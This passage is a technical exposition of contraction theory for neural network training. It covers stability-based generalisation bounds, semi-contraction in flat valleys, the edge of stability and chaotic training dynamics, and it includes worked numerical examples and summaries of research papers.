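The example illustrates a general theorem. Wensing and Slotine prove that natural gradient flow contracts at rate λ in the metric M exactly when the loss curves upwards by at least λ along every geodesic, the counterpart of a straight line when M defines length. Such a loss is called geodesically strongly convex in M. Ordinary strong convexity is the case in which M is the identity matrix and geodesics are straight lines.

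However, a contraction result in an unusual metric can be weaker than it sounds. Kozachkov and colleagues show that if the eigenvalues of two metrics stay between fixed positive limits, distances in the two metrics differ by at most a constant factor. Runs that converge in one metric therefore also converge in the other, but the constant may be large. At the minimum of the Rosenbrock function, the metric makes a move in one direction about 50 times as long as an equal move in another. With a metric that uneven, the guarantee allows the Euclidean distance between two runs to grow about fiftyfold before it shrinks.

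### Two minima

No choice of metric can make training contractive across two separate minima. The simplest example is the double well, a loss with one parameter:

L(θ) = (θ² − 1)² / 4

The loss is zero at θ = 1 and θ = −1, with a hump at 0. Its slope is θ³ − θ and its curvature is 3θ² − 1, which is −1 at the top of the hump and 2 at the bottom of each well.

Suppose two runs start at +0.001 and −0.001 with a learning rate of 0.1. Near the top of the hump, each step multiplies the gap by about 1.1. After 67 steps, the runs have just passed +0.5 and −0.5. They finish at +1 and −1, so the gap has grown from 0.002 to 2. A run that starts at exactly 0 never moves, because the slope there is zero.

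Both runs converge and reach a loss of zero, so an engineer who watched only one of them would see nothing wrong. Learning is contractive when different runs approach one another, whereas convergence only requires each run to settle down. Smoothly falling loss curves are therefore not evidence of contraction.

Both end points are equilibria, where training no longer changes the parameters. If one run starts at +1 and another at −1, neither moves, so the distance between them stays the same in any metric. As Kozachkov and colleagues note, a region of contraction therefore contains at most one equilibrium, and gradient descent on a loss with many separate minima can't be contractive everywhere.

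If a network has a minimum at which two hidden units in the same layer have different weights, swapping those units gives another minimum, so gradient descent on that network can't be contractive over its whole parameter space. But the swap doesn't change the network's output, so this lack of contraction doesn't by itself imply different answers to any query. To connect training with a network's behaviour, we need to know whether gradient descent is contractive in the part of the parameter space that training visits, and whether any remaining differences in the weights affect the outputs.

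### Local contraction

Training is locally contractive if the definition holds within some region and runs that start there never leave it. In the double well, the curvature is positive wherever θ is greater than about 0.577. Under gradient flow, a run that starts above 0.6 stays above 0.6, where the curvature is at least 0.08. Any two runs in that region therefore get closer together as they approach +1.

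Under a different metric, the flow is contractive from every positive starting point. If we track v = 1/θ² − 1 instead of θ, the flow becomes dv/dt = −2v, so the gap between any two values of v shrinks exponentially at rate 2. Davydov and Bullo cite a general result that whenever all nearby runs approach an equilibrium exponentially fast, some metric makes the system contractive throughout that equilibrium's basin of attraction.

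Here too, the ordinary gap may grow before it shrinks. Under gradient flow in the double well, runs that start at 0.001 and 0.002 separate until they are about 0.26 apart, 260 times their initial gap, before they come together. Real training stops after a finite time, so two runs in the same basin could still be far apart when it ends.

### Flat valleys and semi-contraction

Many networks have more parameters than training examples, and the minima of their loss often form connected valleys instead of isolated points. Even a network with two weights a and b can have a valley. Suppose it computes f(x) = abx and has one training example, with input x = 1 and correct answer 1. Its loss is ½(ab − 1)², which is zero for every pair of weights whose product is 1.

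Gradient flow on this loss never changes a² − b². As Davydov and Bullo explain, a system with a conserved quantity can't be contractive, because each run always retains some information about its starting point. For example, a run that starts with weights (2, 0) ends at about (2.06, 0.49), while one that starts with (1, 0) ends at about (1.27, 0.79). The distance between their weights falls from 1 to about 0.84 and stays there. Both trained networks compute f(x) = x, and the loss falls exponentially in both runs.

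Wensing and Slotine describe a well-known condition for such a fall, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality. It holds if the squared length of the gradient is always at least a fixed multiple of the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. The inequality concerns how fast the loss falls, so runs can remain apart in a valley even when it holds.

Semi-contraction is a weaker property that allows valleys. It sets λ to zero in the definition, so distances never grow but need not shrink. (Davydov and Bullo call this weak contraction.) For example, under gradient flow on the loss ½θ₁², which does not depend on a second parameter θ₂, two runs converge to the same θ₁ but keep their original difference in θ₂. More generally, gradient flow on any convex loss is semi-contractive in ordinary distance.

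Suppose gradient flow has only this weaker property, semi-contraction, in some metric, and at least one run stays within a bounded region. Wensing and Slotine prove that every local minimum is then a global minimum, that a continuous path of global minima joins any two of them, and that every run approaches a global minimum.

Wensing and Slotine note that researchers have observed similar connected minima in networks with many surplus parameters. But those networks often have saddle points, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, and typical saddles rule out semi-contraction over the whole space. The two-weight network has a saddle at (0, 0). Its minima also form two separate branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Wensing and Slotine suggest that the theory could apply to regions that exclude the saddles and the starting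 points that lead to them, since almost no starting points lead to a saddle.

### Partial contraction

Some training methods adjust the learning rate according to the current parameters, and this can destroy contraction even on a strongly convex loss such as ½θ². If the learning rate is 1 near θ = 10 and 3 near θ = 9, a run at 10 moves towards zero at speed 10 and a run at 9 moves towards zero at speed 27. The gap between them widens, although both are heading for the same minimum.

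Partial contraction is a way to prove that such runs still converge. It introduces an auxiliary system y that follows the same gradient but takes its learning rate from the actual run:

dy/dt = −ρ(θ(t), t)∇L(y)

Here ρ is the learning rate, which must never fall below some positive value ρ_min. The auxiliary system takes ρ as an external input, so its learning rate doesn't depend on y. If gradient flow with a constant learning rate of 1 contracts at rate λ, the auxiliary system contracts at a rate of at least ρ_min × λ. The actual run θ(t) is one solution of this system, and staying at the minimum is another. The distance between them shrinks to zero, so the run converges to the minimum. The proof doesn't require the distance between two actual runs to shrink at every moment.

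### Very wide networks

A network's predictions can contract even though its parameters don't. In the two-weight network, write p = ab for the prediction on the training example. Gradient flow changes it at the rate

dp/dt = −(a² + b²)(p − 1)

The factor a² + b² sets the speed of learning. In the runs that start at (2, 0) and (1, 0), both predictions start at 0 and approach 1. But the factor starts at 4 in the first run and 1 in the second, so the predictions separate before they agree again, which means that even the predictions are not contractive in this small network.

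Very wide networks, which have a great many units in each layer, behave more simply. Let u be the list of predictions on the N training examples and y the list of correct answers. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, gradient flow gives

du/dt = −K(u − y)

K is an N × N table with an entry for each pair of examples. Each entry is the product of the slopes of the two predictions with respect to a parameter, summed over all the parameters. In the two-weight network, K is the single number a² + b². Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the general version in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). They showed that, with suitable scaling, K approaches a limit as the width grows towards infinity, and that this limit does not depend on the random starting weights or change during training.

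Two runs with predictions u and v then share the same K, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

d(u − v)/dt = −K(u − v)

If the smallest eigenvalue of K is κ > 0, the gap between the predictions shrinks at least as fast as e^(−κt). The predictions on the training data therefore contract in the sense of the definition, but the parameters do not, because training doesn't remove differences in the many directions that leave those predictions unchanged. Practical networks have finite width, so K can change as they learn. However, Davydov and Bullo cite a result that the training errors of networks with many surplus parameters contract with high probability.

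Contraction on the training data doesn't guarantee that different runs will make the same predictions on other inputs. For example, suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single training example at (1, 0). Its prediction for that example is w₁, so training brings different runs to the same w₁. Its prediction at (0, 1) is w₂, which training never changes. Two runs that start with w₂ = 0.3 and w₂ = −0.3 will still predict 0.3 and −0.3 there, however long they train.

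Penalising large weights removes this disagreement. Kozachkov and colleagues analyse kernel ridge regression, which trains a linear model on fixed features of the input and adds a penalty of α/2 times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty adds α to the curvature in every direction, so the model contracts at a rate of at least α, even in directions where the data loss is flat. In the two-weight linear model, w₂ shrinks towards zero in every run. The predictions for the query (0, 1) therefore all converge to zero, but this value comes from the penalty, since the data contain no information about that query.

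### Networks whose own computation is contractive

Researchers also call some recurrent and equilibrium networks "contractive" because of how their internal state changes while the parameters stay fixed. A recurrent network updates its state repeatedly, and an equilibrium network (also called an implicit network) computes its answer by finding a state that its update rule leaves unchanged.

For example, suppose a network with a single state x receives a positive input u and repeats the update

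new x = 0.5x + u

With u = 1, the update x → 0.5x + u is the rule "halve the number and add 1", and the state x approaches 2 from any starting value. For any u, it approaches 2u, so changing the input by 0.01 changes the final state by 0.02. If the coefficient is 0.99 instead of 0.5, the update is still a contraction mapping, but the final state is 100u, so the same change in the input changes it by 1. This kind of contraction limits input sensitivity, but only very loosely when the coefficient is close to 1. Davydov and Bullo give a corresponding formula for networks with many units.

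In *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, Bullo, Coogan and colleagues review ways to build such guarantees into a network so that they hold whatever parameter values training produces. The training itself is not necessarily contractive. For example, an engineer might fix the coefficient at 0.5 but multiply the input by a trainable number θ. If the training loss for θ were the double well, every trained network's state would settle to a unique value for each input, but two almost identical training runs could end at θ = 1 and θ = −1 and give opposite answers.

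## What contractive learning guarantees

Contractive training is algorithmically stable, so the finished network will on average do about as well on new cases as on its training examples. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) introduced the version of stability that most later work uses. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) adapted it to training procedures that make random choices, such as stochastic gradient descent.

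### Why stability limits the gap

Let S and S′ be two training sets of N examples that differ in at most one example, and let θ_S and θ_S′ be the parameters that training produces from them. The training procedure is uniformly stable with constant ε if, for every such pair of sets and every case z,

average of [l(θ_S, z) − l(θ_S′, z)] ≤ ε

Here z is an input with its correct answer, l(θ, z) is the loss on it, and the average is over the random choices made in training. "Uniformly" means that one ε must cover all pairs of training sets and all cases, however unusual.

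The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's expected loss on new cases and its loss on the training examples. The network's loss on any one training photograph is part of its training loss. If we replace that photograph with another from the same source and train again, the original photograph is new to the second network, so the second network's loss on it is, on average, the expected loss on new cases. But the two training sets differ in only one example, so the two networks' losses on the original photograph differ by at most ε on average. The same reasoning applies to every training photograph, so the expected gap is at most ε.

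A lookup table is an example of learning without stability. Suppose it stores the right answer for each training photograph and guesses "bus" or "lorry" at random for every other one. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its training loss is 0 and its test loss is 0.5. Removing a photograph from the training set raises the loss on that photograph from 0 to 0.5, so ε can't be smaller than 0.5.

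The argument assumes that the training examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same source, so it gives no guarantee for a network trained on daytime photographs and used at night. The result also applies only on average over many possible training sets, whereas an engineer usually has just one. *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks* (2022) cites later work showing that uniform stability also gives nearly optimal bounds that hold with high probability for a single training set.

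### From contraction to stability

Kozachkov and colleagues prove that contraction implies stability by treating the replaced example as a small disturbance to training. They write the velocity of the parameters as an average over the examples:

dθ/dt = (1/N) [g(θ, z₁) + … + g(θ, z_N)]

The vector g(θ, z) is the velocity that example z would produce alone. In gradient flow, it is minus the gradient of the loss on z. If its length never exceeds some number ξ, replacing one example changes one term in the sum by at most 2ξ, because the old and new vectors could point in opposite directions. So the velocity changes by at most 2ξ/N.

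Contraction works against this disturbance. Let R be the distance between the two runs, and suppose that training contracts at rate λ in ordinary distance. Then

dR/dt ≤ −λR + 2ξ/N

The right side is negative whenever R is greater than 2ξ/(λN), so any two runs further apart than this move closer together. If they start from the same weights, the distance between them never exceeds 2ξ/(λN).

If training contracts only in a metric other than ordinary distance, the limit on ordinary distance is multiplied by χ, an upper bound on how unevenly that metric stretches different directions. This factor is 1 for ordinary distance and at least 50 for the metric that made the Rosenbrock function contractive.

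It remains to convert a distance between parameters into a difference in loss. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the loss on a single example, seen as a function of the parameters. (This L is a number, unlike the overall loss L(θ).) Two networks whose parameters are R apart then have losses that differ by at most L × R on any case, which gives the theorem:

ε ≤ χLCe^(−λt) + 2χLξ/(λN)

Here t is the training time and C is the largest possible distance between the two starting points. The first term shrinks as training continues, and is zero if both runs start from the same weights. The second term remains, but it is smaller when the training set is larger or contraction is faster.

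Speeding up training doesn't improve the guarantee. Doubling every velocity doubles λ, but it also doubles ξ, so the second term stays the same.

Random batches give a bound of the same form. A batch of b examples contains the replaced example with probability b/N. When it does, the replacement changes the batch average by at most 2ξ/b. The expected disturbance per step is therefore at most 2ξ/N, whatever the batch size.

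*Generalization as Dynamical Robustness* (Kozachkov, Wensing and Slotine, 2023), the journal version of this work, has the same 1/(λN) rate. It also connects the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality to contraction of a model's outputs, and uses this to derive stability bounds for wide neural networks, whose parameters need not contract.

### Two numerical cases

If χ = L = ξ = 1, λ = 0.1 and N = 50,000, the lasting term is 2/(0.1 × 50,000) = 0.0004. If the starting points can be up to 1 apart, the first term takes about 78 units of time to fall to the same size. The bound is very sensitive to the constants. The lasting term rises to 0.04 if λ is 0.001 instead, or to 0.02 if λ stays at 0.1 but χ is 50. L and ξ may also be far above 1 in real networks.

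The second case is simple enough to compare the bound with the exact result. Suppose a single parameter θ is trained to estimate the mean of 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1, and the loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)². Gradient flow moves θ towards the mean at a speed equal to its distance from the mean, so training contracts at rate 1. Replacing a −1 with a 1 moves the mean, and therefore the final value of θ, by 2/1,000 = 0.002.

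If θ starts between −1 and 1, no gradient is longer than 2, so L = ξ = 2. The theorem then bounds the distance between the two runs by 0.004, twice the true maximum, and the gap by 0.008. The true expected gap is the variance of the numbers divided by 1,000, which is at most 0.001, so even for this ideal learner the bound is at least eight times the true value.

### When contraction weakens

Under semi-contraction, λ may be zero, so the two runs need not converge and the disturbance can accumulate throughout training. For runs with the same starting weights, Kozachkov and colleagues obtain a bound of 2χLξt/N. With N = 50,000 and the other constants equal to 1, the bound is 0.004 after 100 units of time and 0.4 after 10,000.

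Growth of this kind can happen. Suppose half of the examples have loss θ and the other half have loss −θ. Their gradients cancel, so the parameter stays where it started. If we replace one example of the first kind with one of the second, the parameter moves at speed 2/N, exactly the rate the bound allows, for as long as training continues.

A falling learning rate can keep the bound from growing indefinitely. For gradient flow on a convex loss with learning rate η(t), the bound becomes 2L²/N times the total of η(t) over the run. If η(t) = e^(−t/100), that total never exceeds 100, so with L = 1 and N = 50,000 the bound stays at or below 0.004. However, this also limits how far the parameters can move, so training may effectively stop while the loss is still high.

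Hardt and colleagues had already proved the step-by-step version for stochastic gradient descent. If the loss on every example is convex and the learning rate never exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature, then after T steps

ε ≤ (2L²/N) × (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T)

If the loss is also strongly convex with parameter λ, the bound is 2L²/(λN), which doesn't depend on the number of steps. The contraction theorem gives the same bound when χ = 1 and ξ = L.

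Training that is only locally contractive can also have a guarantee if the disturbance can't push a run out of the contractive region. Kozachkov and colleagues show that a region of radius B around a minimum is large enough if B > 2χb + 2χξ/(λN), where b is the greatest distance from the minimum at which a run may start. In the double well, for example, the curvature is at least 0.92 between 0.8 and 1.2. With ξ = 1 and 1,000 examples, the guarantee covers runs that start within about 0.098 of the minimum at 1. Networks with random starting weights usually begin much further from a minimum than such a condition allows, so the result is more relevant to the end of training than to the beginning.

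### Momentum

Many engineers train networks with momentum, where each step combines the current gradient with the accumulated earlier ones. A parameter β, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the influence of earlier gradients fades. Hardt and colleagues suggested that momentum might speed up training but make the network generalise less well.

In *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026) bound the distance between the two trained models when the loss on every example is convex, smooth and never negative. Momentum worsens this bound by a factor of at most order 1/(1 − β)^(3/2), which is about 32 for the common setting β = 0.9. The proof works for any β from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and doesn't require the loss to be Lipschitz.

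It also requires a small learning rate. If the largest curvature is h, the standard form of momentum with β = 0.9 needs a learning rate of at most about 0.0025/h, compared with 0.33/h when β = 0.

Their result concerns a weaker kind of stability, which averages the squared distance between models over random training sets and random replacements. Uniform stability has to cover the worst pair of training sets, so the two measures can differ greatly. Lei and colleagues discuss a convex problem by Attia and Koren on which the uniform stability constant of a full-batch momentum method grows exponentially with the number of steps.

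### Bounds for non-convex losses

On a non-convex loss, a gradient step with learning rate η can increase the distance between two runs by a factor of up to 1 + ηh, even when both runs use the same example. Here h is the largest absolute curvature of the loss. With ηh = 0.01, 10,000 steps of this worst case would increase the distance by a factor of about 10⁴³.

Hardt and colleagues avoid this explosion in two ways. First, they use the fact that stochastic gradient descent usually takes many steps before it meets the replaced example. Until then, two runs with the same starting weights and random choices are identical. They also require the learning rate at step t to be no more than c/t for some constant c, so that it is already small when the runs begin to differ. For a loss between 0 and 1, with q = hc, they prove that

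ε ≤ (1 + 1/q)/(N − 1) × (2cL²)^(1/(q+1)) × T^(q/(q+1))

Suppose L = 1, c = 0.5 and N = 50,000, and training takes 500,000 steps of one example each, or ten passes over the data. If h = 2, then q = 1 and the bound is about 0.028. If h = 18, then q = 9 and the bound is about 3. The second bound is useless because two losses between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. So the theorem's usefulness for a network depends heavily on the curvature of its loss.

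The delay before the replaced example appears is essential. Full-batch gradient descent uses every example at every step, so the two runs differ from the start. Suppose the loss on each of 1,001 examples is the double well plus a small tilt of 0.1θ for 501 examples and −0.1θ for the other 500. A full-batch run from θ = 0 goes to the well near −1. Replacing one of the 501 examples with one of the opposite kind reverses the majority, so the run goes to the well near +1. The two runs end about 2 apart, and they would end just as far apart with 1,000,001 examples.

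Stochastic gradient descent with one example per step is much more stable here. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first few random examples push the run off the top of the hump, and it usually reaches one of the wells within 100 steps. The replaced example has at most about a 10% chance of appearing by then, so most pairs of runs end in the same well. Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017) show in *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima* that stochastic gradient descent is also stable on some simple neural networks where full-batch gradient descent isn't.

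Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same random seed on data that differed in one example. The distance between the two networks' parameters grew less than proportionally with the number of training steps, even where their theory allowed exponential growth. It grew faster when the replaced example came at the very start of training, which is consistent with Kwok and colleagues' later finding that early disturbances matter most. Halving the learning rate roughly halved the gap between training and test performance. These experiments suggest that the bounds are loose, though they cover only single replacements in networks that are small by today's standards.

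### Learning can generalise without being stable

The theorem runs in one direction, from contraction to a small gap. Training that isn't contractive, or even stable, may still generalise well.

*The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Yang and Chaudhari, 2025) discusses a data source with only two equally likely examples. For example, suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with the correct answer 1, and we train the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from zero weights until its training loss reaches zero. The model learns w₁ from the first example and w₂ from the second, so it makes mistakes only if one of them is missing from the training set. With 20 random draws, the chance of this is 1 in 524,288. If the loss is half the squared error, the expected gap between test and training loss is about 0.0000005.

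Yet the procedure isn't uniformly stable. Consider a training set with one copy of (1, 0) and 19 copies of (0, 1). If we replace the single copy of (1, 0) with another (0, 1), the weight w₁ stays at zero and the loss on (1, 0) rises from 0 to 0.5. The stability constant is therefore at least 0.5, about a million times the expected gap. It is this large because uniform stability must hold for every training set, including this one, which almost never occurs.

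### A stable learner can be wrong or sensitive to its input

A small gap means only that the training loss and the test loss are close, and both may be high. A procedure that ignores its data and always returns a network that labels every input "bus" has ε = 0, but that network misclassifies every lorry.

Penalising large weights can have a milder version of this effect. In the mean-estimation example, adding a penalty of 4.5θ² to the loss raises the contraction rate from 1 to 10, so replacing a −1 with a 1 moves the estimate by 0.0002 instead of 0.002. But the estimate is also a tenth of what it should be, so a true mean of 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.05. Lei and colleagues express this trade-off by splitting a model's excess test loss into the generalisation gap and the optimisation error, which is how far the training loss is from the best achievable. Contraction can reduce the gap without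 reducing the optimisation error.

A stable training procedure can produce a network that is very sensitive to its input. Suppose a network computes f(x) = wx, and its 1,000 training examples all have x = 1 and correct answers between 999 and 1,001, with an average of 1,000. Gradient flow on half the mean squared error then contracts at rate 1, and w converges to 1,000. Changing one training answer by 2 changes the final w, and therefore the output at x = 1, by 0.002. But changing the input from x = 1 to x = 1.01 changes the output by 10.

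The definition of uniform stability compares two networks on the same case z, not one network's answers to two different queries. The theorem therefore doesn't limit input sensitivity, and proving that training isn't contractive wouldn't show that the trained network is sensitive to its input. So step 2 of the three-step argument needs further support.

### The challenge from random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2017) raised a problem for explanations of generalization based on uniform stability. Zhang and colleagues randomly relabeled the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. Standard image classifiers still learned to reproduce the training labels perfectly with the same training settings.

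A photograph doesn't help to predict a random label, so no network can do better than chance on new cases. The usual loss for classifiers is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With ten equally likely labels, the expected loss on new cases is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. The training loss is close to zero, so the gap between the two losses is about 2.3 or more, and ε must be at least as large as this gap.

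Uniform stability is a property of the training procedure, so it has to cover every possible training set, including randomly labelled ones. The same ε of at least 2.3 therefore applies when the engineer trains the network on the correct labels, even though the real gap is then much smaller. Uniform stability can't explain why the gap depends on the labels.

The result also limits how fast training can contract. If χ = L = ξ = 1 and N = 50,000, a gap of 2.3 is possible only if λ is below about 0.000017. Larger values of L and ξ would allow faster contraction, but the bound on the gap would still have to be at least 2.3.

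The bounds of Hardt and colleagues depend on training time, so they guarantee a small gap only if the network fits its data in a reasonable number of steps. Random labels take longer to fit, but Zhang and colleagues found that they increased training time only by a small constant factor. If training takes three times as many steps at the same learning rate, the convex bound triples, which is too little to explain the change in the gap.

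A more promising reply is to measure stability on the data the network actually learns from. Lei and colleagues study average stability, which can differ between real and random labels because it averages over training sets from a particular source. Their bound also includes the sum of the losses during training, which would be larger if random labels were slower to fit. But their proof covers only convex losses.

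Yang and Chaudhari extend this approach to general deep networks. They compare a run on all the examples with runs that each leave some out, and let Δ be the average increase in loss on an example when it is left out. Under mild assumptions, Δ is close to the expected generalisation gap for large training sets. It changes according to

dΔ/dt = −c(t)Δ + p(t)

The contraction factor c(t) measures how strongly the shared examples bring the losses together, and the perturbation factor p(t) measures how strongly the omitted examples keep them apart. If c(t) never falls below a positive constant and p(t) never rises above another, the equation gives a bound of the same form as the one Kozachkov and colleagues derived. But both factors depend on the labels and can vary during training. For example, p(t) is larger when the gradients of individual examples differ more, as one would expect with random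 labels.

Yang and Chaudhari measured the factors in a network that learned to tell two classes of handwritten digits apart. They used 50,000 examples, left out 100 at a time, and averaged over 100 runs. The contraction factor was mostly positive throughout training, and both factors shrank as training went on. These results help explain a small gap in a network whose loss isn't convex, but they don't give an engineer a guarantee in advance, because measuring the factors requires training the network many times.

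A positive c(t) also doesn't mean that the runs' parameters move closer together, since c(t) concerns only the loss on the omitted examples. In the same experiment, parameter differences persisted and accumulated in directions where the loss had little curvature.

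## Whether real neural network training is contractive

Gradient descent can't be contractive over the whole parameter space of a network that has separate minima. But a training run passes through only a small part of that space, and it might still be contractive there. Some researchers have tested this by measuring sharpness during training, since a gradient step enlarges small differences in any direction where the curvature exceeds 2/η. Others train two nearly identical copies of a network and track the distance between them.

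### The edge of stability

In classical theory, every gradient step lowers the loss as long as the sharpness stays below 2/η. Cohen and colleagues showed in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) that when real networks were trained with a fixed learning rate and the whole training set at every step, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered there. The loss then fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over longer spans. This pattern held across different architectures, datasets and loss functions.

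Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, reproduces the edge of stability in a three-layer network that classifies small photographs. The learning rate is 0.5, so the limit on sharpness is 4. The sharpness climbs to about 4 and stays close to it.

On a simple bowl-shaped loss, a run that crossed the limit would swing more and more widely. This doesn't happen in networks because the curvature of their loss varies from place to place. In *Self-Stabilization* (2023), Damian and colleagues proved that the cubic terms of the loss, which describe how the curvature changes, can create feedback that brings the sharpness back down.

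A loss with two parameters is enough to show the feedback:

L(x, s) = ½sx² − cs

Here x is the position across a valley, and s is the valley's curvature in that direction. The term −cs makes the loss fall as s rises, so gradient descent drifts towards the sharper end of the valley. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step gives

new x = (1 − 0.1s)x

new s = s + 0.1(c − ½x²)

Let c = 0.5. While x is small, s rises by about 0.05 per step. Once s passes 2/η = 20, the swings in x grow, and when x² exceeds 1, s starts to fall. If x = 3 and s = 21, for example, the next three steps take s to 20.6, 20.1 and 19.5. Once s is below 20, the swings shrink, and s rises again when x² drops below 1. The run therefore cycles around the limit instead of diverging. In a real network, the loss can keep falling in other directions during these cycles.

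Litman argues that accounts of this kind explain what happens near the limit, but not why runs get there from an arbitrary start. His own explanation begins with the change in loss over a single step. If the step has length d and the curvature along it averages r (with more weight on the beginning of the step), the loss changes by exactly

−½d²(2/η − r)

So a step lowers the loss if r is below 2/η and raises it if r is above. Adding up all the steps of a run gives

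weighted average of r = 2/η − 2 × (total fall in loss) / E

where E is the sum of the squared step lengths, which also serve as the weights. The total fall in loss is limited because the loss can't go below its minimum. If the run keeps moving, E grows without limit, and the average curvature along the steps must approach 2/η.

Litman's result depends on the condition that the run keeps moving. In the one-weight network with loss (w − 2)² and a learning rate of 0.1, the steps have lengths 0.4, 0.32 and so on, and E never exceeds about 0.444. The total fall in loss is 4, so the formula gives 20 − 8/0.444 = 2, which is the true curvature of this loss and far below the limit of 20. The result therefore explains where the curvature must go in a run that keeps taking sizeable steps, but it doesn't by itself show that a particular network will keep taking them.

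### Oscillation and chaos

A run at the edge of stability overshoots repeatedly, but two such runs needn't move apart. One example is the double well, whose minima at +1 and −1 have a curvature of 2. With a learning rate of 1.2, the stability limit on curvature is 1.67, so a run can't settle at either minimum, but it can settle into a two-step cycle between 1.14 and 0.73. The curvature at these points is 2.89 and 0.60, and the average of 1.75 is above the limit. Nearby runs on this cycle still move closer together, because a small gap between them is multiplied by −2.47 at the first point and by 0.27 at the second, or by −0.68 over the whole cycle.

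Larger learning rates do separate the runs. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025) show how in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, using the same double well. As the learning rate rises, the cycle repeatedly doubles in length until the weight follows no repeating pattern. At a learning rate of 2, the equation has an exact solution, and the motion is chaotic, meaning that it stays bounded while nearby runs separate exponentially. The weight always stays between −1.42 and 1.42, but a very small gap between two runs triples per step on average.

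The Lyapunov exponent is the average, over the steps of a training run, of the natural logarithm of the factor by which a tiny gap between that run and a nearby one grows. A gap that triples at each step gives an exponent of ln 3, or about 1.1, while the two-step cycle has an exponent of about −0.19. If the exponent is positive, training is not contractive in the region where the run moves. A negative exponent means that runs very close to this one approach it in the long run, which is weaker than contraction over a whole region.

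### Lyapunov exponents of real networks

Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, estimated the exponent for a network with 83 parameters that sorts iris flowers into three species from four measurements. They trained it on all 120 training examples at every step, so training itself had no randomness. For each of 500 random starting points, they made five copies with every weight shifted by up to 10⁻⁸, trained all of them, and fitted an exponential curve to the growing distance between the networks.

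At a learning rate of 1, the average exponent was about 0.33, so the gap grew by 39% per step. At that rate, a gap of 10⁻⁸ reaches 1 in about 56 steps. The average includes only the starting points where an exponential curve fitted well and the exponent was at least 0.05, which were about 90% of the total. If the other 10% had exponents of zero, the average would be about 0.30, so the selection doesn't account for the result. A more serious limit is that the exponent describes only the period of fast growth. Later the gap stopped growing exponentially and often rose and fell in a short cycle.

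At a learning rate of 0.01, by contrast, the distances rose and fell irregularly, then increased slowly for the rest of training, without growing exponentially or shrinking steadily. The loss fell smoothly. Reducing the initial disturbance, down to 10⁻¹⁴, didn't change this pattern.

Danovski and colleagues tested whether the slow growth comes from weights wandering at random along flat directions. Such weights would travel a long way in total but end up close to their starting values, and the researchers found none. They think it more plausible that the weights keep moving outwards because the usual loss for classifiers never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the network's scores even after it gets every example right. Two runs that move outwards in slightly different directions drift apart for as long as training lasts.

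Jiménez-González and colleagues then studied a larger network, with about 50,000 parameters, that recognises handwritten digits. They varied the learning rate and counted how many of 50 starting points showed exponential separation. The count rose from none at small learning rates to nearly all at large ones, with most of the increase between rates of 1 and 10. At a rate of 10, the average exponent was about 0.68, so the gap almost doubled at each step. In their main example, this growth lasted about 30 steps, enough to enlarge a gap by a factor of about 700 million.

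The network needed the fewest training steps to classify 90% of the test images correctly at a learning rate of about 7.5, close to the point where exponential separation became nearly universal. Jiménez-González and colleagues found the same pattern with other datasets, deeper networks and different activation functions. They suggest that chaos helps the network explore many possible solutions. A simpler explanation could also fit the results: a larger learning rate moves the network further at each step, so training should speed up with the rate until instability begins to do damage. Both explanations predict that the best rate lies near the onset of chaos. Distinguishing them would require changing the amount of chaos without changing the step size.

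*Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, reduces the network at each point along the training path to a single number, chosen so that the distances between different moments of training change as little as possible. The sensitivity is still detectable in these numbers, and the estimated exponent stays close to the original. This reduces the computation needed to look for sensitivity in larger networks, though the test used the same small digit classifier.

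The exponential separation happens in the first few dozen steps, before the sharpness settles near 2/η, so these exponents don't measure the edge of stability itself. Jiménez-González and colleagues found exponential separation and the edge of stability at similar learning rates, and suggest that the chaotic phase leads up to the edge of stability. Danovski and colleagues also saw exponential separation in a digit classifier whose loss was still falling smoothly, so a smooth loss curve doesn't rule it out.

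### Generalization without contraction

The theorem that contraction leads to good generalization doesn't apply to a chaotic run. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) offers a replacement, which relies on the fact that runs can move apart in a few directions while getting closer in many others. Suppose each step stretches the gaps between runs by a factor of 1.5 in one direction and halves them in another. Two runs may move apart, but the area covered by a cloud of runs shrinks by a quarter per step. The runs end up spread over a set with fewer dimensions than the parameter space.

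Tuci and colleagues measure the size of this set by its "sharpness dimension". They take the logarithms of the stretching factors, using the largest value found anywhere on the set and averaging over random batches. They then add the logarithms from largest to smallest, stopping before the total becomes negative. If the logarithms are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.4, the first two add up to 0.2, and the third would bring the total to −0.2, so the dimension is 2 + 0.2/0.4 = 2.5. If all the logarithms are negative, as in a contractive process, the dimension is zero.

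They prove an upper bound on the generalization gap of the worst network in the set. The bound is a sum whose main term grows with the square root of the ratio of the dimension to the number of training examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, 60,000 training examples and a typical choice of the bound's free constant (δ = 0.01), the main term falls below 0.1 only if the dimension is about 8 or less, whereas the smallest network in their experiments has 12,960 parameters. The bound also has a term for how much the final set reveals about the training data, which could be large.

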